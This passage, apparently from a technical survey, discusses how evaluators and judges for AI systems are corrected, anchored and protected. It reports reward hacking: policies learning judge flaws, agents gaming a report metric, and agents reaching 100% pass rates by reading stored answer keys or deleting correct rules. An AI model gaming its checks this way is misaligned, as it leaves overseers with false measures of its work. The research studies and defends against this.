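A search with an archive compares agents scored at different times, so the developer has to recompute their scores whenever the weights change. With GRPO, the weights can change at every training step without making comparisons unfair, because it compares only answers to the same prompt from the same step.

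### Stability and speed of correction

Freezing an evaluator keeps scores comparable, but it also gives the policy time to learn the evaluator's flaws. The Red Queen Gödel Machine allows evaluator swaps after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on evaluations, which limits rescoring. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, it rescores at most 24,576 records, whereas rescoring everything after each evaluation would take about 75 million. But the periods between possible swaps get longer, and the last two each cover a third of the run, so a flaw that appears early in one of them can go uncorrected until that period ends.

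Continuous reweighting can respond sooner, but with less evidence. Suppose one evaluator is right 85% of the time and another 80%. If their errors are independent, a developer needs about 460 labeled outputs for the expected difference in their accuracy to reach two standard errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, about 280 are enough, because shared mistakes cancel in the comparison. If the weights change sharply after every ten labels, the changes will mostly reflect noise.

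The source of the corrections matters as well as their speed. Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, simulated a policy and a judge that learn from each other, in a setting small enough that every possibility could be listed. The internal score kept rising, but true quality stopped improving after the first round and the judge tracked it less and less well. Slowing the judge down or correcting it from outside helped most. Slowing it made sense there because its own updates were making it worse. If updates come from reliable labels, delay mainly gives the policy longer to exploit a flaw.

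### Anchors and their noise

Correcting evaluators reliably requires a check from outside the mixture, because an error that all the evaluators share won't show up when their scores are compared. Human labels can cover qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear. But they are slow and expensive to collect, and people may have the same biases as models trained on human preferences. Executable tests are easy to repeat and apply the same standard every time, but they check only what their author thought to test.

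As Afrin and Shihab showed, noise in an anchor looks like a shared error. Suppose five evaluators correctly give an answer 7, and a human grader gives it 5. Measured against the grader, all five are two points too high. In general, if the anchor's score is q + η, evaluator j's measured error is

(q + e_j) − (q + η) = e_j − η.

The same −η appears in every evaluator's measured error, so it doesn't change how much the evaluators disagree. A developer might mistake this shared term for a bias in the panel and replace good evaluators.

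A second anchor removes this noise only under certain conditions. Let E be the mixture's error, and let η₁ and η₂ be the anchors' errors, all averaging zero. The developer measures the mixture's error against each anchor, multiplies the two results for each answer and averages the products. The expected value is

Var(E) − Cov(E, η₁) − Cov(E, η₂) + Cov(η₁, η₂).

This equals Var(E) if all three covariances are zero, so the anchors' errors must be uncorrelated with each other and with the mixture's error.

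If the anchors and the mixture share a bias, the method does not detect it. Suppose people, a held-out judge and the mixture all overrate long answers, and this shared error has a variance of 0.5. If their other errors are independent, the covariance between any two evaluators' errors is 0.5, and the estimate comes out 0.5 too low because it leaves out the shared error entirely.

Afrin and Shihab therefore consider the method most credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge. But if a checker is exact, a developer can measure the mixture's error against it alone. The correction is needed when neither anchor is exact, which is also when independence is hardest to establish.

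Even with suitable anchors, a useful guarantee takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab's figure is roughly 100,000 answer pairs, because the allowance for sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs. In their test with 80 pairs, the allowance was about 36 times the estimated variance, so making the two equal takes 36², or about 1,300, times as many pairs. Their guarantees also don't cover a policy that trains together with its evaluators.

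### How many labels a judge can save

A developer with few labels might have a judge grade many more outputs and use the labels only to correct the judge's bias. To estimate how often a model is right, the developer starts with the share of all outputs the judge approves, then adds the share of labeled outputs that are right minus the share of labeled outputs the judge approves. If the labeled outputs are a random sample, this estimate is correct on average, however biased the judge is.

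Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when a judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades, no unbiased method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the developer still needs a share 1 − ρ² of the labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, and ρ² can't exceed one half in this case.

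The table applies their formula to a model that is right 90% of the time. All three judges give the correct verdict on 90% of its answers.

| Judge | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 1,000 |
| Lenient | 95% | 55% | 824 |
| Catches every wrong answer | 89% | 0% | 556 |

In their experiments with yes-or-no verdicts, judges cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models graded a much weaker one, Llama-2-7B. Larger reductions are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model it grades could reduce the labels needed by a factor of up to eight.

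The limit also applies to a majority vote, so a panel saves more labels only if its combined verdict matches the truth more closely. But the limit applies to estimates of a model's average performance from randomly chosen outputs, and doesn't directly determine how many labels a developer needs to set weights.

Dorner and colleagues also show how an evaluator can fail once a model becomes more accurate than it, even if the model isn't gaming it. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Two better models get all of those right and some of the others, so their true accuracies are 90% and 95%. When graded against the judge's answers, the 90% model scores 90%, because it repeats half of the judge's mistakes. The 95% model repeats only a quarter of them and scores 85%, so training against this judge would reward copying its errors.

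### Evaluators that evolve with the systems they grade

Several projects from 2026 try to improve evaluators along with the systems they grade. *DUET* evolves an agent that solves tasks together with one that grades them, and *Verify by Doing* evolves agents and their evaluation without external feedback. *DecoEvo* gives the solver and the rubric generator separate objectives, because choosing rubric changes by the solver's score would make an easier rubric look like progress.

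The system in *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a metric from small detectors, each of which looks for a particular fault. Its search favors metrics that agree with ten reference items and with the consensus on unlabeled outputs, and the system audits them against a separate anchor that the search never reads. When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards tied to the anchor, the metric collapsed into a detector with no useful content. Favoring consensus may have contributed, because detectors that never report a fault agree with one another perfectly.

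With the anchor in place, the system achieved 88% to 110% of the improvement in programming, database queries and report writing that the same agents made when ground truth or the best available rubric guided them. The agents still learned to game the metric for reports, and an independent judge detected this. After Zhang and colleagues repaired the metric with one new detector, another judge preferred the improved agents' reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it chose a winner.

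Ten items are very few for choosing a metric. A metric that is right 70% of the time has about a 3% chance of matching all ten labels by luck. In a search through 100 unrelated metrics of this quality, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 94%, so the separate anchor is essential.

A gain on the labels used for selection can also shrink on new cases. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, evolved a judge's rubric using customer-service tasks with known outcomes, then froze it. On the tasks used to select the rubric, the judge's agreement with the true outcomes rose from 65.4% to 76.9%. On held-out tasks, the judge was not significantly better than one with a generic rubric. Its rate of passing failed attempts was 11.5%, compared with 17.3% for the generic judge, a difference of only three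 attempts.

### Protecting the anchor

Optimization can exploit an anchor's faults too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that reached a 100% pass rate by reading stored answer keys, although their true success rate was 68%. In another case, one wrong label led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules to make the system match it. The paper's proposed safeguards include isolated test environments, frozen holdout sets and fixed checks that can overrule an LLM judge. These examples come from a single model family, but the problems could arise with any anchor that an agent can read or that nobody checks for errors.

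A developer can also limit how much information about the anchor reaches the search. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) does this for AI systems that run research by repeatedly editing code. The search uses one metric at every iteration, and every ten iterations a gate also compares results on an audit metric. If the audit fails, the model that proposes edits gets only a standard notice, with no scores or examples. No part of the loop ever reads a third, blind group of tests, which a separate script runs offline to check whether the search has overfitted to the audit metric.

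Over 300 iterations, the gate makes only about thirty such comparisons, so little information about the audit metric reaches the search. A mixture that updates its weights from anchor labels at every step passes on far more, and the policy can gradually learn the anchor's mistakes through the weights. Detecting this requires keeping some labels out of the updates entirely.
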